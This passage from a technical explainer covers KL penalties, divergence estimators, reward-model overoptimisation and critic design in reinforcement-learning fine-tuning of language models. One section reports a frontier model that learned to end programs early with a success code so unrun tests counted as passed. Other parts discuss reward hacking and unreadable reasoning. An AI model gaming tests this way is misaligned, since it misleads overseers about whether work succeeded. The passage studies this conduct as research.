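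A suitable $\beta$ is hard to guess in advance. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence instead and let a simple controller adjust the coefficient after each batch:

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

If the policy has drifted too far, $\beta$ rises by at most 2 per cent per batch, so doubling takes at least about 35 batches. InstructGPT instead kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.02. Sebastian Raschka's textbook chapter *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning* gives a usual range of 0.001 to 0.05 for GRPO.

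### The best policy under the penalty

If the policy could take any form at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for $R$, which gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The reference model cancels, leaving

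$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without reinforcement learning, starts from the same formula.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and only B earns a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, B's weight becomes $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$ against 0.9 for A, so its probability rises to 0.45. B's probability would be only 0.23 at $\beta = 1$ and more than 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$.

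One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds under the optimal policy by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.02$, that factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. With coefficients this small, the penalty does little to stop the optimal policy from favoring higher-scoring answers, and mostly slows training toward that policy.

When two answers have equal rewards, their exponential factors cancel, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. With a right-or-wrong reward and a small $\beta$, the optimum is close to the reference model's distribution restricted to correct answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) points out the drawback that a correct but unusual solution stays as rare, relative to a common correct one, as it was before training.

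### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training code estimates the divergence at each position from the one token the policy sampled there. John Schulman, PPO's first author, compared three estimators in a blog post, and practitioners still use his names for them. In the table, $u$ is the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. The table applies each estimator to a policy that now gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, while the reference model still gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.511.

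| Estimator | Formula | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log u$ | −0.588 | 1.609 | 0.511 |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.734 |
| k3 | $u - 1 - \log u$ | 0.212 | 0.809 | 0.511 |

The k1 estimator is the log-ratio, which is unbiased but noisy, and it can be negative even though the KL divergence is never negative. k3 adds $u - 1$ to k1. This term averages to zero over the policy's samples and usually cancels much of the noise. k2 is biased, but the bias is small when the policy and the reference model are close.

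Amini, Vieira and Cotterell remove the noise from sampling each token in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) by computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position. In the example, this gives 0.511 every time. The only remaining noise comes from sampling the preceding text.

### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

PPO for RLHF puts the KL penalty in the reward, where the KL estimate is treated as a constant that affects how much an update raises or lowers the probabilities of the sampled tokens. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, so the gradient includes the derivative of the estimate itself. DeepSeek's researchers moved the penalty to keep the advantage calculation simple.

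The placement affects what the training minimises. The divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so a change in the policy alters both the value at each sample and how often each sample occurs. The full gradient has a term for each effect:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \hat{k}\right]}_{\text{estimate in the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{k}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta\right]}_{\text{estimate in the reward}}$$

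Each placement supplies only one term. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the result of differentiating each estimator. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, analysed k1 and k3 in both placements and trained language models with all four combinations. In the two-token example, with the log-odds of B as the only parameter, the correct gradient is 0.549.

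| Version | Average gradient | What it minimises | Training by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.549 | The intended divergence | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.549 | The intended divergence | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | The divergence with the models swapped | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.149 | The intended divergence minus the swapped one | Collapsed |

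When the k1 estimate, $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, is used as a loss term, the reference model's log-probability has zero gradient because it does not depend on $\theta$. The remaining gradient, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, averages zero over samples from the policy. The term therefore adds noise to the updates without penalizing divergence from the reference model, even though the logged KL estimate looks reasonable.

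k3 in the reward is worse, because k3 is large whenever the models disagree, in either direction. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the policy has moved to 0.99 and 0.01. k3 is 0.19 for the common token and 45 for the rare one. Charging that to the reward punishes the policy for sampling the very token it has neglected, which pushes it further from the reference model.

k3 in the loss, GRPO's version, does pull the policy back, but towards a different optimum. Tang and Munos give its formula. Applied to answers A and B, it puts B at 0.59 when $\beta = 0.5$, above the intended 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$ it puts B at 0.91, which leaves the wrong answer with 9 per cent where the intended penalty would leave 0.04. The swapped divergence charges heavily for abandoning anything the reference model considers likely.

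These examples involve a single choice. In a longer text, an early token also affects how far the two models diverge later, and a loss computed separately at each token doesn't account for that effect. Using k2 in the loss is therefore correct for each position taken alone but not for the whole answer. A penalty in the reward accounts for the later effect if each token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens.

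This matters more when the policy is far from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school competition mathematics with $\beta = 0.001$. GRPO's version and the correct one reached much the same reward at each level of divergence, since the two divergences nearly agree when the models are close. They also trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, from which it differed much more. There the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

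Shah and colleagues also found a difference in ordinary reasoning training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with answers of up to 1,024 tokens and no stale samples. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's average scores with k1 in the reward were higher than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the sciences. Both models did better with k1 in the reward, but only Qwen's results support the claim that a correct gradient helps most outside the training subject.

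Reusing old answers adds another error because the samples come from an earlier policy. Raschka describes a correction from DeepSeek-V3.2 that multiplies the estimate in the loss by the policy's probability ratio. Differentiating that product gives both terms of the gradient. For k3 in the example, the two terms are 0.400 and 0.149, which add up to the correct gradient of 0.549.

### Over-optimised reward models

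Researchers added the KL penalty to RLHF to compensate for weak reward models. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task. Labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to GPT-2.

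Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with progressively smaller KL penalties. As the penalty shrank, labellers at first liked the summaries more, then less and less, although the reward model predicted continued improvement.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model played the part of the human judge. It labelled the data for training smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

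$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, whereas the whole gain is gone at $d = e^{a/b}$. In terms of divergence, the policy is at its best after about 14 per cent of the distance at which it is back where it started. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak.

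These curves suggest using the penalty to stop the policy near the peak. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted only like early stopping, since at a given divergence, policies trained with it had the same gold score as policies trained without it. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to their settings.

The penalty also did little to prevent forgetting. InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's ability on standard language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues tried to recover it by raising $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The regressions remained, and the reward fell considerably. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better.

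*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty has a more basic weakness. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model while being no more useful than that model.

Suppose the reference model produces some answer with probability $10^{-12}$, and the policy raises that to one in 10,000. This adds only 0.0017 nats to the KL divergence, because the other 9,999 answers in 10,000 are unchanged. If the probability of a reward error larger than $r$ falls as $e^{-r}$, an error that rare is about 28 points and adds 0.003 to the average reward. If it falls as $1/r^2$, the error is a million points and adds 100, which is more than the added KL penalty at any usual value of $\beta$.

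Kwa and colleagues tested open reward models and found that the reward distributions appeared to have light tails, so the proof identifies a possible failure rather than an observed one. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence would guard against this failure better. This divergence is the average squared probability ratio under the reference model, minus one. For the same move, it is about 10,000, while the KL divergence is 0.0017. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a chi-squared penalty on theoretical grounds and found that it prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in several environments, including RLHF.

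### Why reasoning training dropped the penalty

A verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise can be wrong by at most one point. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) removed the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero for a similar reason. Their reward came from a rule that compared only the final answer with the known solution. They wrote that such a reward "cannot be hacked in the same way" as a general reward model.

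*DAPO* also argues that a model learning long reasoning must move far from its starting point, so restricting that distance is unnecessary. A calculation supports this. The optimal policy's penalty never exceeds its gain in reward, which is at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its total divergence from the reference model is therefore at most $1/\beta$, or 50 nats at $\beta = 0.02$. That averages about one nat per token in a 48-token summary, which is a very large change, but only 0.002 nats per token in a 24,000-token answer. The policy could instead use the 50 nats to raise a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 at about 18 positions, but it would then have to match the reference model everywhere else.

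Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, make the exploration argument for a case where it is especially plausible. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin each answer with a word that sets how long it will think. The original model never wrote such a word unprompted, so penalising departures from that model would have worked against the training. After 90 training steps without the penalty, the model's answers were 41 per cent shorter on average, and its accuracy on a mathematics test had fallen from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent.

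Dropping the penalty also saves the memory for the reference model and the time to run it on every answer. But neither Yuan and colleagues nor Kassenaar and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalty, and the breakdown of improvements in *DAPO* doesn't include removing it. These papers show that reasoning training can succeed without the penalty, but they don't measure how much removing it helps.

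Raschka's small experiment appears to supply the missing comparison. He trained Qwen3 0.6B with GRPO and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. According to a Korean-language course summary on PyTorchKR (2026), the results table in his code repository lists scores of 15.2 per cent for the untrained model, 47.4 per cent after 50 steps without the KL term, and 0.4 per cent after 100 steps with it.

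However, the two runs had different lengths. At step 50, the run with the KL term had reached about 40 per cent accuracy, so the gap at equal length was roughly seven percentage points. A longer run without the term also lost accuracy later, though it did not collapse. Raschka warns that single runs vary too much for firm conclusions.

How the code implements the KL term matters more than the number of steps. The code adds $0.02 \times (\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$, summed over the answer, to the loss, so it uses the k1 estimator directly as a loss term. According to Tang and Munos's analysis, this applies no penalty. Each update lowers the probability of the answer the policy has just sampled. These changes cancel on average while the steps are tiny and the samples come from the current policy, but they add noise that grows with the length of the answer.

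Around step 200 all rewards fell to zero, so GRPO's advantages were also zero and only this KL term was still updating the model. The model's output degenerated into random tokens. Shah and colleagues also found the same version unstable in several runs. Raschka's result therefore shows the danger of a common programming mistake, but we can infer little from it about a penalty with the correct gradient.

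When every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from the reward, and even a correct KL penalty only moves it back towards the reference model. Raschka suggests adding a small reward for correct formatting so that the advantages do not all fall to zero.

Other evidence supports keeping the penalty. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, using answers from policies several updates old. Training became unstable without a penalty but was stable with $\beta = 0.005$, both for k1 in the reward and for k3 in the loss. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on mathematics. The likely reason is that clipping only stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved too far, whereas the penalty pulls it back. In their on-policy runs, however, larger values of $\beta$ lowered accuracy, so the penalty seems most useful for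 stabilising training on stale data.

The anonymous developer towardtype1 provides much weaker evidence in *qwen2.5 0.5b gsm8k*. Their half-billion-parameter model lost its answer format when trained without a KL penalty, and training only a small set of added parameters fixed the problem. Some limit on drift therefore helped, but it did not have to be a KL penalty.

### Gamed tests and unreadable reasoning

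The argument that verifiers are safe from gaming is stronger for mathematics than for programming. Matching a final number leaves little room for tricks, but a program runs in the same environment as the tests that check it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes a frontier OpenAI model that learned during training to end the program early with a success code, so the tests never ran but counted as passed.

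The formula for the optimum shows when a KL penalty could help. Suppose the reference model solves a task honestly in 10 per cent of attempts and cheats in one in a million. Both kinds of answer earn a reward of 1, so the optimal policy keeps them in their original proportions and cheats in about one of every 100,000 passing answers.

On a task that the reference model never solves honestly, cheating is the only way to score. If the reference model cheats in one answer out of a million, training raises that to more than half of all answers once $\beta$ falls below $1/\log(10^6)$, or about 0.07. The usual values of $\beta$ are all below that. A larger $\beta$ would prevent this, but it would equally suppress an honest solution that began at one in a million, because the penalty depends only on how unlikely an answer was under the reference model.

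So the penalty should protect best on tasks the model can solve, and least on the hard tasks where labs most want to use reinforcement learning. Even the protection on solvable tasks may not last, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and a trick it learns on impossible tasks can spread to solvable ones.

By the same reasoning, the penalty should keep chains of thought readable. A clear proof and a garbled one with the same correct answer earn the same reward, so the optimal policy favors the clear one as much as the reference model does. In practice, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read, even though its training included a KL term with $\beta = 0.001$. To address this in DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced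 accuracy.

That case does not rule out a benefit from a stronger penalty, since its coefficient of 0.001 is at the bottom of the usual range and training ends long before the optimum. There is little direct evidence. Shah and colleagues, who ran the most thorough of these comparisons, measured accuracy and stability but not cheating or legibility.

### Moving the reference model

The reference model can also be replaced during training, a middle option between keeping it fixed and using none. According to Raschka, DeepSeek-R1's training replaced it every 400 steps.

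*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) makes resets a central part of its method. It reports that in long runs the KL term comes to dominate the loss and updates shrink. It therefore keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was still improving after more than 2,000 steps. The recipe also included clip-higher and a filter that removed prompts that were too easy or too hard, so the results do not isolate the effect of the resets.

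Liu and colleagues argue that researchers who drop the penalty often start from raw pretrained models, whereas their own starting model could already write coherent chains of thought, an ability worth preserving. Kassenaar and colleagues successfully trained the same distilled DeepSeek model without a penalty, but for only 90 steps. The two results are compatible if drift becomes a problem only in long runs.

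The optimum also shows what resets give up. If training reaches $\pi^*$ and that policy becomes the new reference model, the next optimum multiplies in another factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$. After $n$ such rounds the policy is

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{nR(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is what a single round with the coefficient $\beta/n$ would have produced. With $\beta = 0.5$, answer B goes from 0.10 to 0.45, then 0.86, then 0.98. Resets thus keep a steady pull against sudden changes while gradually removing the limit on total distance, and any bad habit the policy has picked up by the time of a reset becomes part of the new standard. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

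The reference model can also be a stronger teacher model instead of an earlier version of the policy. *KDRL* (2025) uses such a teacher and combines the KL term with GRPO's reward. The penalty then pulls the policy towards better answers rather than keeping it near its old ones.

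## The critic, and why it fails on long reasoning chains

Clipping and the KL penalty limit how far the policy moves, but the direction of each update depends on the advantages, which PPO computes from the critic's predictions. On long chains of thought, PPO's usual settings can make those advantages so misleading that training makes the model worse.

### From predictions to token advantages

The critic is a second language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of next-token probabilities. At each position, it predicts the average final reward the policy will get if it continues from the prompt and the answer so far. This prediction is written $V(s_t)$. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, $V(s_t)$ is the estimated probability that the answer will be correct. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and a target, which in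 the simplest case is the reward the finished answer received.

A good token raises the chance of success and a bad one lowers it. The temporal-difference error measures this change:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero before the last token if there is no KL penalty. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the last error is $R - V(s_T)$, the final reward minus the last prediction.

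With a perfect critic, $\delta_t$ would be the token's advantage. A real critic makes mistakes, and a single error depends heavily on two of its predictions. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), as set out by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, therefore adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

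The full formula also discounts later rewards, but language model training usually leaves that out. At $\lambda = 0$ only the token's own error counts. At $\lambda = 1$ all the errors count equally, and every prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a four-token answer earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 before the four tokens.

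| Token | Prediction before it | Error $\delta_t$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.428 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.346 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last column is easiest to compute backward from the last token. Token 3 gets 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.785, and token 2 gets −0.4 + 0.95 × 0.785 = 0.346.

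The critic's predictions imply that token 2 was a mistake, cutting the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2. Token 2 still gets a positive advantage at both settings because the final answer was correct. The choice between 1 and 0.95 hardly matters in an answer this short.

Suppose the same mistake happens 1,000 tokens before the end, and the prediction stays at 0.2 for the next few hundred tokens. At $\lambda = 1$ the token's advantage is still 0.4. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it is about −0.4, because the later recovery has almost no weight. If the critic is right, −0.4 is the better estimate, since the token did lower the chance of success and the recovery came from luck or later skill. If the critic is wrong, the update makes a good token less likely.

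A wrong critic does less harm at $\lambda = 1$, where its prediction serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but do not change the average update. At lower values of $\lambda$, the advantage also contains predictions made after the token, which depend on the token chosen, and errors in those predictions act like false rewards. According to Schulman and colleagues, the gradient estimate has high variance at $\lambda = 1$, while lower values reduce that variance and introduce bias only if the critic is inaccurate.

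### How the final reward fades

When the model receives a single reward at the end, that reward enters the calculation only through the last error. Its weight in the advantage of token $t$ is therefore $\lambda^{T-t}$, which shrinks exponentially with the distance to the end.

| Distance from the last token | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (start of a 48-token summary) | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
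| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

With λ at its common default of 0.95, the first token of a short summary gets 9 per cent of the final reward directly. A token 1,000 places from the end gets essentially none, so its advantage depends almost entirely on how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens.

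This would be harmless if those predictions were accurate, because they would already reflect the answer's chance of success. But many implementations also use $\lambda$ to build the critic's training targets, by adding the GAE advantage to the critic's old prediction. At $\lambda = 1$ this target is the final reward. At 0.95, the target for an early position is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions, which lie 20 tokens ahead on average. If the critic learned each target exactly and treated every position separately, information about the reward would take about 500 rounds of training to move back 10,000 tokens. Real critics generalise between positions, so the delay is shorter, but the early targets still consist almost entirely of the critic's old predictions.

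Such a critic can also look more accurate than it is. Qi and colleagues tracked explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that the critic's predictions account for. With targets built at $\lambda = 0.99$, it quickly approached 100 per cent, but the policy's training remained unstable. Explained variance was high because the critic had learned to predict targets made largely from its own output.

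### VC-PPO and the critic's starting point

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance traced PPO's collapse on long reasoning to this fading reward and to the critic's initialization. They first taught Qwen2.5-32B the format with brief supervised training on a few dozen examples, then trained it with PPO on mathematics, giving a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. With the usual settings, the answers quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell.

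The verifier did not reward answers for being short, so the researchers looked at the advantages. RLHF implementations commonly start the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both networks output a number for a piece of text. But a reward model is trained to score finished answers. It tends to give an answer a low score for being incomplete, and the earlier the cut-off, the lower the score.

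A critic should instead predict the eventual reward. If the policy solves half the problems, the average reward is 0, so the critic's average prediction at the start of an answer should also be 0. If it predicts −0.6 there, the first tokens look far better than expected even when they contribute nothing. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens did have higher advantages. They argue that the policy therefore came to favour early tokens and stopped writing long answers.

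A low prediction at the start of a response raises the advantage of every token the policy could choose there, so at $\lambda = 1$ the effects would cancel on average. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token also gets credit for the rise in the critic's prediction that follows it. A phrase such as "So the answer is" can make unfinished text look nearly complete, which would raise the prediction of a critic copied from a reward model. The phrase would then get credit for that rise whether or not the answer is correct. This would reward finishing early, which is consistent with the shrinking answers, although the paper does not test this explanation separately.

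Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two repairs.

- **Pretraining the critic.** Before reinforcement learning starts, they freeze the policy, let it generate answers and train the critic to predict the actual rewards. The critic's error first drops quickly, as its predictions move into the right range, and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic learns which tokens help during the slower phase.
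- **Separate lambdas.** The critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$, so the final reward reaches every position at full strength. The policy's advantages keep a lower value, which reduces noise.

Accuracy on AIME varied with the length of critic pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The researchers suspect that 150 steps caused overfitting. The following results compare the methods in longer runs, with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

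| Method | Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | No critic | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

The repairs stopped the collapse, but they made PPO better than GRPO only at some values of the policy's $\lambda$. VC-PPO scored below GRPO at both 0.9 and 1. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 per cent in mathematics, the main subject of the training data, against GRPO's 38.9. But GRPO was slightly ahead on graduate-level science questions, by 49.4 to 48.8 per cent, and the two were almost level on programming contests.

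In the two best settings, even at 0.99, the final reward has almost no direct weight at the start of an answer several thousand tokens long. The policy still learned well, so its training must have relied on the critic's predictions for most of the answer. Fading seems to be harmful mainly in the critic's training targets. Once the critic learns from the real outcome, the policy can learn well even with considerable fading in its own advantages.

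Yuan and colleagues also argue that a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy's updates. This is true of the baseline prediction, but advantages computed with $\lambda = 0.95$ or $0.99$ also contain later predictions, and any errors in those bias the updates.

### Adapting lambda to the length of the answer

A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long answers very differently. At 0.95, the advantage at any position mainly reflects the next 20 tokens or so, which is a fifth of a 100-token answer but only 0.2 per cent of a 10,000-token one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a follow-up from the same ByteDance group, make the window proportional to the answer's length $L$. The weights in the GAE sum add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so they set

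$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward's weight at the first token is then nearly the same for every length:

$$\lambda^{L} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

This follows from the standard limit $(1 - x/L)^L \to e^{-x}$, with $x = 1/\alpha$. Therefore $\alpha$ determines how much of the final reward reaches the start of an answer directly.

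| $\alpha$ | Used by | $\lambda$ for a 10,000-token answer | Final reward's weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Yue and colleagues | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1 | Wei and colleagues | 0.999 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | Wei and colleagues | 0.9998 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | Wei and colleagues | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

With the original $\alpha$ of 0.05, the final reward's weight at the first token is constant but still negligible, so the method cannot have helped by carrying that reward back to the start of the answer. It did widen the window from 20 tokens to 500 in a 10,000-token answer, which makes the advantage depend less on small, unreliable changes between neighbouring predictions. Later work chose larger values of $\alpha$, which do carry a useful part of the reward back to the start.

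*VAPO* combined the adaptive $\lambda$ with six other changes and trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model. It reached 60.4 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for *DAPO* and 5 for ordinary PPO. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. The team then removed one change at a time.

| Change removed | AIME 2024, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Pretraining the critic | 11 |
| Separate lambdas for critic and policy | 33 |
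| Adaptive $\lambda$ (fixed at 0.95 instead) | 45 |
| Clip-higher | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several answers per prompt | 55 |

The three changes to the critic and how it is used mattered most. Without critic pretraining, training collapsed as it did under ordinary PPO, so the other six changes could not make up for a poorly initialized critic.

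*VAPO*'s ten-point lead over *DAPO* is weaker evidence that critics are better than group averages, partly because the methods differed in other ways, such as *VAPO*'s extra imitation of correct answers. *VAPO* stayed slightly ahead without that imitation, but it fell behind *DAPO* when $\lambda$ was fixed at 0.95, so the benefit of a critic depended on a setting that researchers had only just started to adjust.

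### How well critics rank reasoning steps

These repairs stop a bad critic from ruining training, but even a well-trained critic may still be unable to tell a good reasoning step from a bad one. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *VinePPO*. They trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on school mathematics with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. To check the critic's estimates, they had the policy continue the answer 256 times from each reasoning step and used its success rate as an estimate of the true value, with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

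In the 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the critic often gave high predictions to hopeless partial answers and low predictions to promising ones. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to about 65 per cent. The researchers then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did so about as often as random guessing would, one time in five.

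The critic's errors also grew as the answer went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic partly memorises. Early steps resemble those in previous answers to the same problem, while later steps vary more and require the critic to generalise. If so, longer chains of thought would make the problem worse, although the experiment did not include any.

The researchers searched over PPO's main settings, so careless tuning cannot explain this result. Fading rewards cannot explain it either, because the researchers chose $\lambda = 1$, which made the critic learn from the actual outcomes. The critic's explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which they took as a sign that it was well trained.

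A critic can score well on explained variance and still be useless for ranking steps. Suppose success rates differ between problems with a standard deviation of 0.35, while steps within an answer move the rate by only about 0.1. A critic that predicted only how hard each problem is would explain $0.35^2/(0.35^2 + 0.1^2)$, or 92 per cent of the variance, but would give the same prediction for all five candidate steps. GRPO estimates a problem's difficulty from its group average, without a second network. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so learning to predict the few that do would reduce the critic's overall error only slightly.

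*TPPO* (2026) found the same weakness by comparing the critic's predictions with values estimated from extra continuations. It checked only whether the two moved in the same direction from one point to the next. The PPO critic got the direction right 50.3 per cent of the time early in training, which is about chance, and 45.9 per cent later. *S3AC* (2026) points to two causes that apply especially to long answers. The initial policy produces few long, correct answers for the critic to learn from, and the critic's newly added output layer can dominate its first updates.

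### Replacing the critic with extra rollouts

Language models make it easy to measure the value of a partial answer instead of predicting it. A robot cannot usually return to the middle of a fall, but a language model can continue from any piece of text. VinePPO, the method that Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, does this at every reasoning step:

1. It splits the answer into steps, mainly at line breaks and punctuation.
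2. From the start of each step, the policy writes $K$ new continuations, nine by default, and the verifier checks them.
3. The share of correct continuations becomes the estimated value $\hat{V}$ at that point.
4. Every token in the step gets the advantage $\hat{V}(\text{after}) - \hat{V}(\text{before})$.

The extra continuations serve only to estimate values, and PPO then updates the policy on the original answer as usual. The advantage formula matches GAE's at $\lambda = 0$, the setting that depends most on accurate values. That setting works here because the estimates are right on average.

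These estimates are also noisy. When the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from nine continuations is typically off by 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates by 0.24. But these errors are independent and average out over many answers, whereas a critic that has learned the wrong value for a certain kind of step makes the same error whenever that kind of step appears.

VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods with both models and on both sets of problems. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 3 and then 9 raised accuracy. Each training step took longer with VinePPO than with PPO, 380 seconds instead of 80 for the small model and 583 instead of 312 for the large one, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so these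 results are good evidence that the critic's errors limited PPO's performance.

VinePPO's extra computation makes it much less practical for long chains of thought. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, notes that the number of extra continuations grows with both $K$ and the length of the answer. Longer answers also make each continuation longer. If an answer has ten steps, and VinePPO generates nine continuations per step that average half the answer's length, it generates about 45 extra answers' worth of text for every training answer. Under the same assumptions, a 24,000-token chain of thought with a step every 100 tokens would require about 1,080. Longer steps would reduce this number, but good and bad tokens within a step would again get the same credit.

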